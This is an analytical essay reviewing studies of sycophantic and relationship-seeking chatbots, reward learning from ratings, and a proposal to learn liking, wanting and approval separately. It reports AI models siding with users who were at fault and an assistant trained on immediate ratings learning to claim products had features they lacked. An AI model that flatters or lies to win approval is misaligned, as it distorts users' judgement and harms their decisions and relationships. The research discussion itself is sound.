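The GPT-4o episode had no control group, but later experiments did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. On 2,000 posts to a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, recounts an example from the study in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

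Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. One of these also varied how friendly the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), this AI was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

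The table shows the estimated effect of the approving reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
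| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

"Repair" meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. Participants trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

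The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, the critical AI also condemned people whether or not they deserved it, so some participants may have been right to rate it lower and not to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement because many readers had already found the person at fault, though their verdict reflects the norms of one American website. All three experiments measured intentions or messages after a single session, so they do not show that anyone's relationship suffered.

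Cheng and colleagues asked participants to judge the quality of the reply, not how pleasant it was to read. Many of those who had the flattering AI described it as objective, fair or honest. In the live chats and the first imagined-conflict experiment, they did so about as often as people who had the critical AI. They apparently could not tell that the flattering AI had been built to agree with them. If the pleasure of being right raised their ratings, it did so by changing what they thought was a good answer. Rewording the question to ask for a considered judgement would probably not remove that influence.

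### Approval at the time and regret later

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They searched for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what happened to the user next. In a typical case, a user asked Claude to write messages to a partner and sent them word for word.

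Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and estimated the risk of serious distortion at roughly 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. But when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, the share was well below average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant wrote afterwards that "it wasn't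 me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

The two sets of ratings came from different conversations, so they don't directly show people changing their minds. Researchers often counted a harm as real because the user expressed regret, which partly explains the low ratings in that group. Users who press the rating buttons may also be unusual. Selection by regret is less of a problem for the finding that users rated risky conversations more highly, but each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful one.

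Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it were the exception, and still gave more thumbs-up than average. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and most of these users said they still believed them instead of expressing regret. People can't regret a mistake until they discover it, so waiting for their later opinion will not always correct their first one.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model passes this bias on to an assistant. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering answers. They kept the answer that a standard reward model scored highest, choosing from larger and larger sets of candidates. Choosing from more candidates neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much. Engineers had trained the reward model to favour honest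 and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why it was less biased than raw thumbs data.

Animals and people pursued things they did not seem to like, such as the painful rod and the worthless cocaine button. The ratings of flattering answers suggest that designing an assistant to serve liking instead of pursuit can also fail, because people approved of answers that left them less willing to mend a friendship or that they later wished they had ignored. None of these studies measured felt liking directly, but it is a likely reason for the approval. Even a hedonist would object to training on that liking, since a few minutes of feeling vindicated could deprive someone of months of pleasant company.

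### Ratings given after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that the value of advice usually depends on what happens when someone follows it. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict that outcome, and the advice has just influenced her prediction, so an assistant can earn a high rating by making her too optimistic.

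Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying the cheapest suitable set is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. An assistant falsely tells her that a set has 8K, and she is 90 per cent sure this is true. She expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and gives the assistant a good rating, although the purchase is actually worth −1. An honest answer that no set in the shop has 8K would be less pleasing to hear but would leave her better off, with 0.

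Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and some would be harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model plays the shopper and decides what to buy. An evaluator rates the conversation only after the simulation reveals whether the product meets her need. This outcome depends on the product's actual features rather than the assistant's claims about them, so the assistant gains nothing by lying. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, provided its errors do not depend on the assistant's answer.

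Researchers trained small open models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and university courses, collecting 11,000 comparisons for each. When they trained the models on immediate ratings, user satisfaction rose but the real value of the advice fell, and in the shopping task it became negative. The assistant learned to say that products had features they lacked. When they trained the models on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value both rose.

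Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained shopping assistants on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant about three products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 right after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
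|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that relied on them would have seen no reason to choose the second. People who used the first assistant rated it more than a point lower once they knew the outcome. This is firmer evidence than the thumbs data from Claude because the same participants rated the same conversation twice.

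However, a larger language model supplied all the comparisons used in training, both immediate and with hindsight, and people took part only in tests afterwards. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because the researchers assigned each requirement, a single fact settled whether the product met it, and the answer arrived within minutes. For the man who shouted at his sister, a simulation would have to predict how two people will behave over months, and its designers would have to decide which results count as good. Liang and colleagues accept that such long chains of events will need more flexible simulations.

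Hindsight ratings can mislead in other ways. When sound advice turns out badly through bad luck, a rater who knows the result may blame the adviser. A hindsight rating of a long episode also measures only remembered utility. And if the advice has changed what users believe or care about, they will judge the outcome by their new standards. Hindsight ratings include evidence about results that immediate ratings lack, but they still measure satisfaction, which may differ from what users would endorse after reflection.

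### What rankings leave out

Even if raters judged every answer perfectly, their rankings would show which answer is better but not by how much. For this reason, no training method that uses only rankings can always find the model its developer would most prefer, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*.

Suppose a developer can release only one of two models and tests them on three prompts. Model A gives safe medical advice on the first prompt, where model B makes a dangerous error. Model B has slightly better style on the other two. The rankings favour B by two to one. If avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is better by 100 to 0.4. But if all three differences are worth 1, B is better by 2 to 1. The rankings are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only rankings must make the same choice in both and will be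 wrong in one. More rankings of the same answers would not help. The developer would not have to choose if it could build a model with both safe advice and good style, but training often involves trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test comparisons through one training run, the model's fit to 27 per cent of them was worse at the end than at the start.

The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this frequency doesn't measure how important the difference is. Almost everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would give both improvements about the same score. Most real datasets also contain only one comparison of any two answers, so there is no frequency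 to measure.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, which took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than ranking them. The reward model then learns to predict these amounts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method finds the most preferred model if the data are complete and money measures value consistently. In their experiments, rewards learned from the amounts predicted the amounts raters gave for new pairs with 56 per cent less error than rewards learned from rankings. This is partly expected, since only the first set of rewards was learned from amounts, but it shows that the rankings did not contain the same information.

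The raters named sums without having to pay them, so their answers are weaker evidence than real spending. The proof also concerns one developer with consistent preferences, but the data come from several raters who may value money differently. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by rescaling each rater's amounts.

Measuring how strongly people prefer an answer could help with sycophancy if they recognise the harm. A flattering assistant might win many comparisons by a little and lose a few by a lot, such as when it encourages someone to stop taking a medicine, and rankings would not record the size of those differences. But the proof takes the strength of a preference as given, whatever produced it. The man who has just heard that his sister owes him an apology might offer more for that answer than for a candid one. As with Feldman's museum visitor and the dinosaur, the size of his offer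 does not show how much good the answer does him.

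## A month of daily conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked how people's feelings about a chatbot changed over a month of daily conversations, which a rating of one answer cannot show. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems. They measured liking and wanting separately to find out whether people could come to want a friendly chatbot more while liking it less, as some drug users do with a drug.

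Before the trial began, a third of the participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. Most of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used an app designed for companionship.

### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues call a chatbot relationship-seeking if it does things like joke, express feelings, claim personal experiences, confide in the user and show that it cares about the relationship. They could have instructed a chatbot to behave this way, but users can override those instructions during a conversation. When simulated users asked instructed models to be less friendly, the models' relationship-seeking scores dropped by about 4 points on a ten-point scale.

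The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction:

new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the team collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a more detached one to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. The multiplier λ controls how much of the vector is added or subtracted. The trial used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model behaves as Meta released it. In a separate test, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking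 as λ rose, and its replies stayed almost as coherent.

Increasing the vector's λ from −1.5 to 1.5 also raised the model's score on a standard sycophancy test from 37 to 89 per cent. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but flattery could still explain some of its results.

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one dose, and participants talked to their assigned version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or debated government policy, and whether the model remembered their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

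After every conversation, participants in the main trial rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Each Friday they rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. Psychologists call this sadness separation distress, and Kirk and colleagues used it as their main measure of wanting. At the end of the trial, participants said how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future.

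### Appeal and attachment over four weeks

The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two negative doses, which made the model cold and formal. Differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100. For questions people answered more than once, they are averaged over the month.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change in the difference over the month |
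|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Shrank |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Shrank |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, at the end of the month, they still rated them higher, but by only 4 points. About half of this change came from the relationship-seeking models' scores, which fell by 0.17 points a session. The rest came from the cold models' scores, which rose by 0.19 points a session.

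Talking about personal matters had a similar effect. People liked these conversations more than political ones at first, but the difference faded. Meanwhile, they came to rely on the AI more, and the gap in reliance between personal and political conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The model's memory made almost no difference to how much people liked it.

The researchers found no evidence that any of this improved participants' health. They combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health, mostly depression, anxiety and general well-being, and another for social health, mostly loneliness and social contact. Compared with the cold models, the relationship-seeking ones changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations and social health by +0.05, and neither difference was statistically significant. People did feel slightly better straight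 after talking to a warm model, but this benefit also shrank as the month went on.

The trial rules out a large effect of warmth on emotional health, since the plausible range was −0.10 to 0.06 standard deviations. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it cannot show whether talking to one is better than not. A month of short conversations also cannot show what years of use would do.

At the end of the month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better. But the policy conversations were unusual because the researchers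 had told the model to argue for one side. The benefit may have come from a daily debate, which few people have with a chatbot.

### Why moderate warmth had the largest effects

Doubling the dose from 0.5 to 1 made the chatbot less appealing. People found the moderately warm model the most engaging, and it also produced the most attachment and the strongest intentions to seek AI companionship. By contrast, larger doses of addictive drugs usually create more dependence.

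Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that gushes or describes experiences it can't have had may remind people that they are talking to a machine. The coherence test makes it unlikely that people simply disliked garbled replies, but the trial did not test the uncanny valley explanation. Researchers could test it by building a vector that makes a model warm without making it claim to have lived a human life, and seeing whether the strongest dose still puts people off. The exact peak is also uncertain because the trial used only five doses.

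Ordinary chatbots may already be close to the level of relationship-seeking at which people in the trial became most attached. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like the trial's model at a λ of 0.28. If a company kept making its assistant warmer for as long as users' ratings improved, it would probably stop near a λ of 0.5, where attachment was also highest.

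### What early ratings overstate

Kirk and colleagues infer that ratings of single conversations, which companies often use in training, overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking assistant in the long run. Their figures support this, since the warm models' advantage in the first session was almost three times as large as their advantage at the end of the month.

However, the warm models still had higher engagement ratings in the twentieth session, so a company that waited a month and trained only on those later ratings would still make its assistant warmer. Later ratings were more useful in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues because buyers had found out by then whether the advice was false. Here, nothing happened that would show participants that an enjoyable conversation had been a mistake. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the warm models would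 have lost their lead after about 11 more sessions, but the trends might equally have levelled off.

A company could look at helpfulness ratings instead. People found the warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout the month, so those ratings would have given the company no reason to add warmth. The cold models also became more appealing over time, which suggests that users could get used to a more businesslike assistant. But Kirk and colleagues point out that their participants were paid to keep coming back, and ordinary users might leave before they got used to it.

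Waiting also creates a problem, because the chatbot can change the user in the meantime. After a month, people who used the warm models saw their AI as 14 points more of a friend and less of a tool, although most still thought of it mainly as a tool. They were also somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. If their later ratings favour warmth, that may be partly because using a warm chatbot changed what they expect from chatbots.

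### Whether sadness at parting is "wanting"

The trial provides no direct evidence about incentive salience, even though the paper uses the terms "wanting" and "liking" from addiction research. Incentive salience can act on people without their noticing, whereas sadness on a Friday afternoon is a conscious feeling about something ending. A participant might feel sad because she enjoyed the conversations, because she had hoped to finish discussing a problem, or because the end of any routine makes her a little sad.

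Separation distress fits better into the psychology of attachment. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all the established signs of attachment. A summary from Harvard lists four: trying to stay close to someone, feeling distress at losing them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the rest of life. Trying to stay close is the sign most like pursuit, but Kirk's participants had a fixed timetable, so they could not choose to talk to the AI more often.

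Another question in the trial, whether participants wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, came closer. The researchers combined it with a question about acting on the AI's advice and called the result reliance. The warm models raised reliance by only 2.7 points, less than half their effect on sadness. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed companion users over time, included another promising question, about whether people spent more time with their companion than they had intended. Agreeing suggests that a person feels a pull that conflicts with their plans.

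At the end of the trial, participants learned that the researchers were about to shut down the servers. They could finish immediately or give up some unpaid time to say goodbye to their AI. About 44 per cent stayed, and they had reported far more sadness at parting than the rest (66 points against 36), which suggests that the sadness ratings were meaningful. But people with warm models were not significantly more likely to stay than people with cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Kirk and colleagues suspect they were curious how such a formal system would respond. Nearly 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the other models.

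The timing of the sadness also complicates the claim that wanting grew. Sadness increased at every dose, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. They may have wanted it no more than before and reported more sadness because the loss was close. This cannot explain why sadness grew faster with the warm models, but that difference was small and only just statistically significant.

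### People who wanted the AI more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one for liking (engaging and likeable combined) and one for sadness at parting, because averages cannot show whether the same people who tired of the AI also grew attached to it. Liking and sadness both rose for nearly half of the participants, and both fell for about a fifth. Roughly one in eight liked the AI more while becoming less sad to leave it. The remaining 23 per cent liked it less while becoming sadder to leave it, a pattern the researchers call "decoupled dependency".

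Relationship-seeking models made this pattern more common than cold models did, by 4 to 5 percentage points, or about one extra person in every 20. The difference was 8 to 9 points, or about one extra person in every 12, between people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking model and people who debated policy with a cold one.

These figures reflect only the direction of each trend, not its size. A participant whose liking fell and sadness rose by one point each counts the same as one who came to dread the conversations but couldn't bear to lose them. The sadness trend also comes from only four answers to one question. Nobody diagnosed these participants with a dependency, and most of them probably did not have one.

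The extra cases could appear even if the warm models didn't increase wanting. Suppose sadness rises for 70 per cent of people with either kind of model because the trial is ending, regardless of whether their liking changes. If liking falls for 30 per cent of people with a cold model and 37 per cent with a warm one, the pattern will appear in 21 per cent of people with cold models and about 26 per cent with warm ones. That is roughly one extra case for every 20 people, caused entirely by the warm models losing their novelty. In the real trial, sadness did grow slightly faster with the warm models, so some of the extra cases probably reflect a change in wanting, but the headline figure doesn't show how many.

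Kirk and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which check only whether the pattern became more common. Such tests are defensible when researchers have predicted the direction, but they let a result reach significance on weaker evidence. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. The effects on average liking, sadness and intentions are more secure because the researchers planned those comparisons in advance and tested them in both directions.

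### One conversation compared with twenty

After a month of conversations, 44 per cent of people said goodbye to the AI, compared with 28 per cent of those who had only one session. People in the month-long trial were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so the comparison does not establish that repeated use made people attached. Someone who signs up for 20 conversations with a chatbot may be keener on chatbots to begin with.

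Each trial assigned participants to doses at random. A month of using warm models strengthened people's intentions to seek AI companionship, whereas a single conversation with a warm model had no clear effect a month later. This is better evidence that repetition matters, but a significant result in one trial and not in the other does not prove that the two effects differ.

People who already used AI heavily were sadder at parting from the chatbot and much more likely to want AI companionship later. People with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging, yet were more likely to say they would seek its company in future, perhaps because they had few alternatives. These differences appeared across the trial as a whole, and the researchers found no group that was especially sensitive to the combination of a warm model and emotional topics.

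### Healthy attachment

Couples who have been together for years often feel less excitement than they did at first but would be much sadder to separate, and people don't usually call this dependency. If a chatbot user's feelings change in the same way, falling enjoyment and growing attachment may be nothing to worry about.

Kirk and colleagues accept that this happens in healthy relationships, but argue that their participants were not in one. In a good relationship, people feel better understood over time and gain something that justifies the attachment. In the trial, the sense of being understood and connected fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm models. The researchers also detected no improvement in emotional or social health from those models.

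This is good evidence against the suggestion that the trial recorded a deepening friendship, but weaker evidence that the attachment was bad for people. Over the month as a whole, participants with warm models still felt more understood than those with cold ones. Four weeks of conversations with an AI that someone else chose may also be too short to produce the benefits of a friendship, and many participants had not been looking for one. A participant could reasonably be glad to have had company she would miss, but the researchers did not ask whether people approved of becoming attached, so the results provide little evidence about endorsed wants.

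### Longer studies and freer use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of the same length in which people could use the chatbot as much as they liked. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of the conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But in every condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, had less contact with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use.

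Neither trial found that a more sociable chatbot made people less lonely. They differ on attachment, which warmth increased in Kirk's trial. One likely reason is that a friendlier voice changes a chatbot less than a steering vector does. Fang's trial could also have missed a small effect more easily, because it had about 110 people for each combination of voice and topic, while Kirk's had about 400 at each dose. An earlier report on Fang's trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), linked voice with less loneliness and dependence than text after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment can mislead, because using voice or text may itself affect how long people talk.

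Heavy use is linked to loneliness, and could be either its cause or its result. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to separate these possibilities by surveying adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

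Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Only the first result held up with a broader measure of social connection. They urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The first result fits Kirk's finding that people with poorer social health expected to seek more AI companionship. The second does not contradict Kirk's finding that warmth had no effect on social health, because Folk and Dunn compared more use with less, while Kirk's team compared different chatbots that people used for the same amount of time.

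The most favourable evidence comes from people who chose an AI partner for themselves. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. Participants said the relationships made them feel better, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. Some became more willing to wait for a human partner who would treat them well. But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit, and said it had left them less interested in human romance.

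Ten of the 16 relationships were ongoing, and the researchers recruited mainly from online communities devoted to AI companions, so people who had tried a chatbot and quickly lost interest were unlikely to take part. Participants had also turned to AI for reasons such as a lack of support from other people, so they may have had more to gain than the average British adult. Their accounts could be accurate even though Kirk's trial found no benefit on average, because an average can hide large gains for a few people and harm to a few others. The comparison with a drug is also closer to an unendorsed want than anything Kirk's team measured, because people don't usually say they can't quit something unless part of them wants to.

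## A proposal to learn liking, wanting and approval separately

Kirk's trial measured enjoyment and attachment, but not approval. A 2018 proposal would have an AI system learn separate scores for liking, wanting and approval, then combine the three to decide what to do. It grew out of an online discussion of Berridge's work among people interested in AI safety.

### How the distinction reached AI researchers

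The AI Alignment Forum's *Wanting vs Liking*, an index of posts on the subject, begins with *Are wireheads happy?* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2010). Alexander asked whether people with an electrode in their brain's reward circuitry would enjoy it or only want to keep the current on. He also used the distinction between wanting and liking to defend people whom economists might call insincere. For example, a man who says he values his family but works overtime to buy a phone may enjoy his family more but be more motivated to work.

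Alexander asked whether a benevolent AI should serve liking or wanting. He worried that serving only liking could end in something close to the electrode, and that serving only wanting could give people piles of things they do not enjoy. One reader objected that he had used "utility" to mean both what choices reveal and pleasure, and Alexander agreed that he had confused the two.

The next year Luke Muehlhauser introduced the same readers to the brain research in *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (Muehlhauser, 2011), he used it to argue against trying to make a superintelligent AI safe by programming it to maximise pleasure. He pointed out that rats short of sodium want salt they have never enjoyed, so animals do not act for pleasure alone.

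In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (July 2011), Alexander suggested that a brain might have both states because liking is how reinforcement feels from the inside, and wanting is how the resulting motivation feels. For example, someone who has enjoyed popcorn at the cinema learns to want it there, but feels no urge for it at a car dealership. He warned that formal research did not take this view.

The salt lever is as much a problem for this account as for standard reinforcement learning, because the rats began to want the salt before anything had reinforced it. Treating the lack of sodium as a new context does not help, because the rats had learned nothing in that context. The κ model of Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem because wanting in that model does not depend on reinforcement alone.

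Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that "liking" helps learning by providing an immediate, provisional estimate of a thing's long-run value, which the brain can later cancel. For example, a sweet taste could count in a food's favour straight away, and the brain could reverse this if the food turned out to provide no energy. If Dayan is right, a system that maximised "liking" would be maximising an animal's initial estimate of long-run value, before any correction.

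Alexander added approving as a third dimension in another 2011 post. He used the term for thoughts that fit a person's self-image, such as "I ought to learn a language." People can approve of something for years without feeling any motivation to do it.

### Eight combinations

*Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (Nandi et al., 2018) turns these three dimensions into a scheme for AI. It defines liking as experienced pleasure and wanting as incentive salience. Approving means thinking that one should do something because it fits one's self-image or serves one's goals. Approving is close to endorsement, but someone can approve of an action out of vanity or habit, without having reflected on it.

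Each state can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Nandi's team found an example of each, partly inspired by Alexander's.

| Liking | Wanting | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Being in love |
| Yes | Yes | No | Eating chocolate |
| Yes | No | Yes | A hobby that one rarely gets round to |
| Yes | No | No | Eating foie gras |
| No | Yes | Yes | Running, just before the runner's high |
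| No | Yes | No | Taking a drug one no longer enjoys |
| No | No | Yes | Working |
| No | No | No | Torture |

The full table shows that none of the three states guarantees another. Nandi's team conclude from this that the states are independent, but the states could still usually occur together, and the team accept that the three influence one another. The entry for work also conflicts with the team's own definition, under which wanting must always precede action, so nobody would go to work without wanting to. People evidently do, and the most likely reason is considered desire, which the scheme leaves out.

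### Three scores for the same situation

Nandi's team propose listing the states a situation can be in, then learning three reward functions over that list. For a household assistant, the list would contain the possible states of the living room.

The assistant scores liking by recording people's facial expressions as they go about their lives and converting each expression into a number, though it could use questionnaires instead. It scores wanting by applying inverse reinforcement learning to their choices, and approving by asking them to rate each state numerically. Engineers then rescale the three scoring functions so that their numbers are comparable.

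The choice data are the weakest match for what they are supposed to measure, incentive salience, because choices also reflect much else, as they did for the hypothetical drug user. If a dieter resists sugar half the times he sees it, the noisy-choice formula gives eating and resisting the same score, however hard he finds it to resist. His approval of the diet also influences his choices, so adding an approval score to a score inferred from those choices counts his approval twice.

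### Bob and the sugar

Nandi's team illustrate the scheme with Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. They made up his scores.

| State | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw sugar and ate it | 5 | 20 | −10 |
| Saw sugar and did not eat it | 0 | −20 | 5 |
| Did not see sugar or eat it | 0 | 0 | 5 |

They draw on economics, voting theory, constitutional law and moral philosophy to list three conditions that a good rule for combining the scores should meet. If one state beats another on all three scores, it should also win overall. Approval should be able to veto a result, as a constitution can overrule a passing majority. And the rule should avoid letting one score fall far behind the others.

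They then try three rules. The first uses the wanting score alone, which describes how Bob acts. The second subtracts each score from 100, squares the three gaps and prefers the state with the smallest total. Under the third, if a state's lowest score is below −5, that score becomes its total. Otherwise, if its approval score is below 0, that becomes the total. If neither condition applies, the total is the average of the three scores.

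For comparison, the table also includes two simpler rules, a plain sum and a veto that excludes any state with negative approval before adding up the rest.

| Rule | Ate sugar | Resisted it | Never saw it | Best of the three | Best once he has seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting alone | 20 | −20 | 0 | Eat | Eat |
| Sum | 15 | −15 | 5 | Eat | Eat |
| Squared gaps from 100 | −27,525 | −33,425 | −29,025 | Eat | Eat |
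| Approval veto, then sum | Excluded | −15 | 5 | Never see it | Resist |
| Thresholds | −10 | −20 | 1.7 | Never see it | Eat |

The threshold rule protects Bob's diet only if he never sees the sugar, which is the outcome it favours. Once the sugar is in front of him, the rule favours eating it, because a wanting score of −20 for resisting is worse than an approval score of −10 for eating. His disapproval is therefore overridden when he most needs it to prevail.

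This rule can also break the first of the three conditions that Nandi's team say it meets. Suppose one state scores −4 for liking, −4 for wanting and −1 for approving, and another scores −3, −3 and 1. The second state is better on every score, but the rule ranks the first higher because it gives the first its approval score of −1 and the second its average of about −1.7.

The rule with squared gaps depends heavily on the target of 100. With a target that distant, the rule works almost like a plain sum. If the target were 20, the totals would be −1,125 for eating and −1,025 for never seeing the sugar, which would reverse the answer. Nothing about Bob gives a reason to choose one target over the other.

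### Whether the scales are comparable

Adding the scores makes sense only if a point of liking is worth the same as a point of approval. Nandi's team call for normalisation but do not specify a method. An obvious one is to rescale each signal so that its worst state scores 0 and its best scores 1, but this removes differences in strength between the signals. Eating the sugar then scores 1 for liking and 0 for approval, while never seeing it scores 0 and 1. In the original numbers, Bob disapproved of eating the sugar much more strongly than he enjoyed it. After normalisation the two cancel out, and his craving makes eating win by 2 points to 1.5.

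Normalised scores also depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the engineers add a friend's wedding, which scores 50 for liking, 20 for wanting and 5 for approving. Sugar now gets only 0.1 for liking, because the wedding is ten times as enjoyable. Eating the sugar falls to 1.1, while never seeing it stays at 1.5, so adding the wedding reverses the assistant's choice about Bob's diet, even though the wedding may be months away. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from voting theory that Nandi's team cite among their sources of inspiration.

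Engineers could ask Bob how much pleasure he would give up to keep to his diet. His answer would put liking and approval on one scale, but it would itself be a considered judgement, so what he approves of would in effect determine how much each counts.

### A craving as a vote or a cost

A plain sum counts Bob's craving in favour of eating, like any other reason. Parfit's addictive drug example raises the same difficulty for theories that add up desires. An assistant using the sum would have a reason to put sugar in front of Bob, since this could move him from a state worth 5 to one worth 15.

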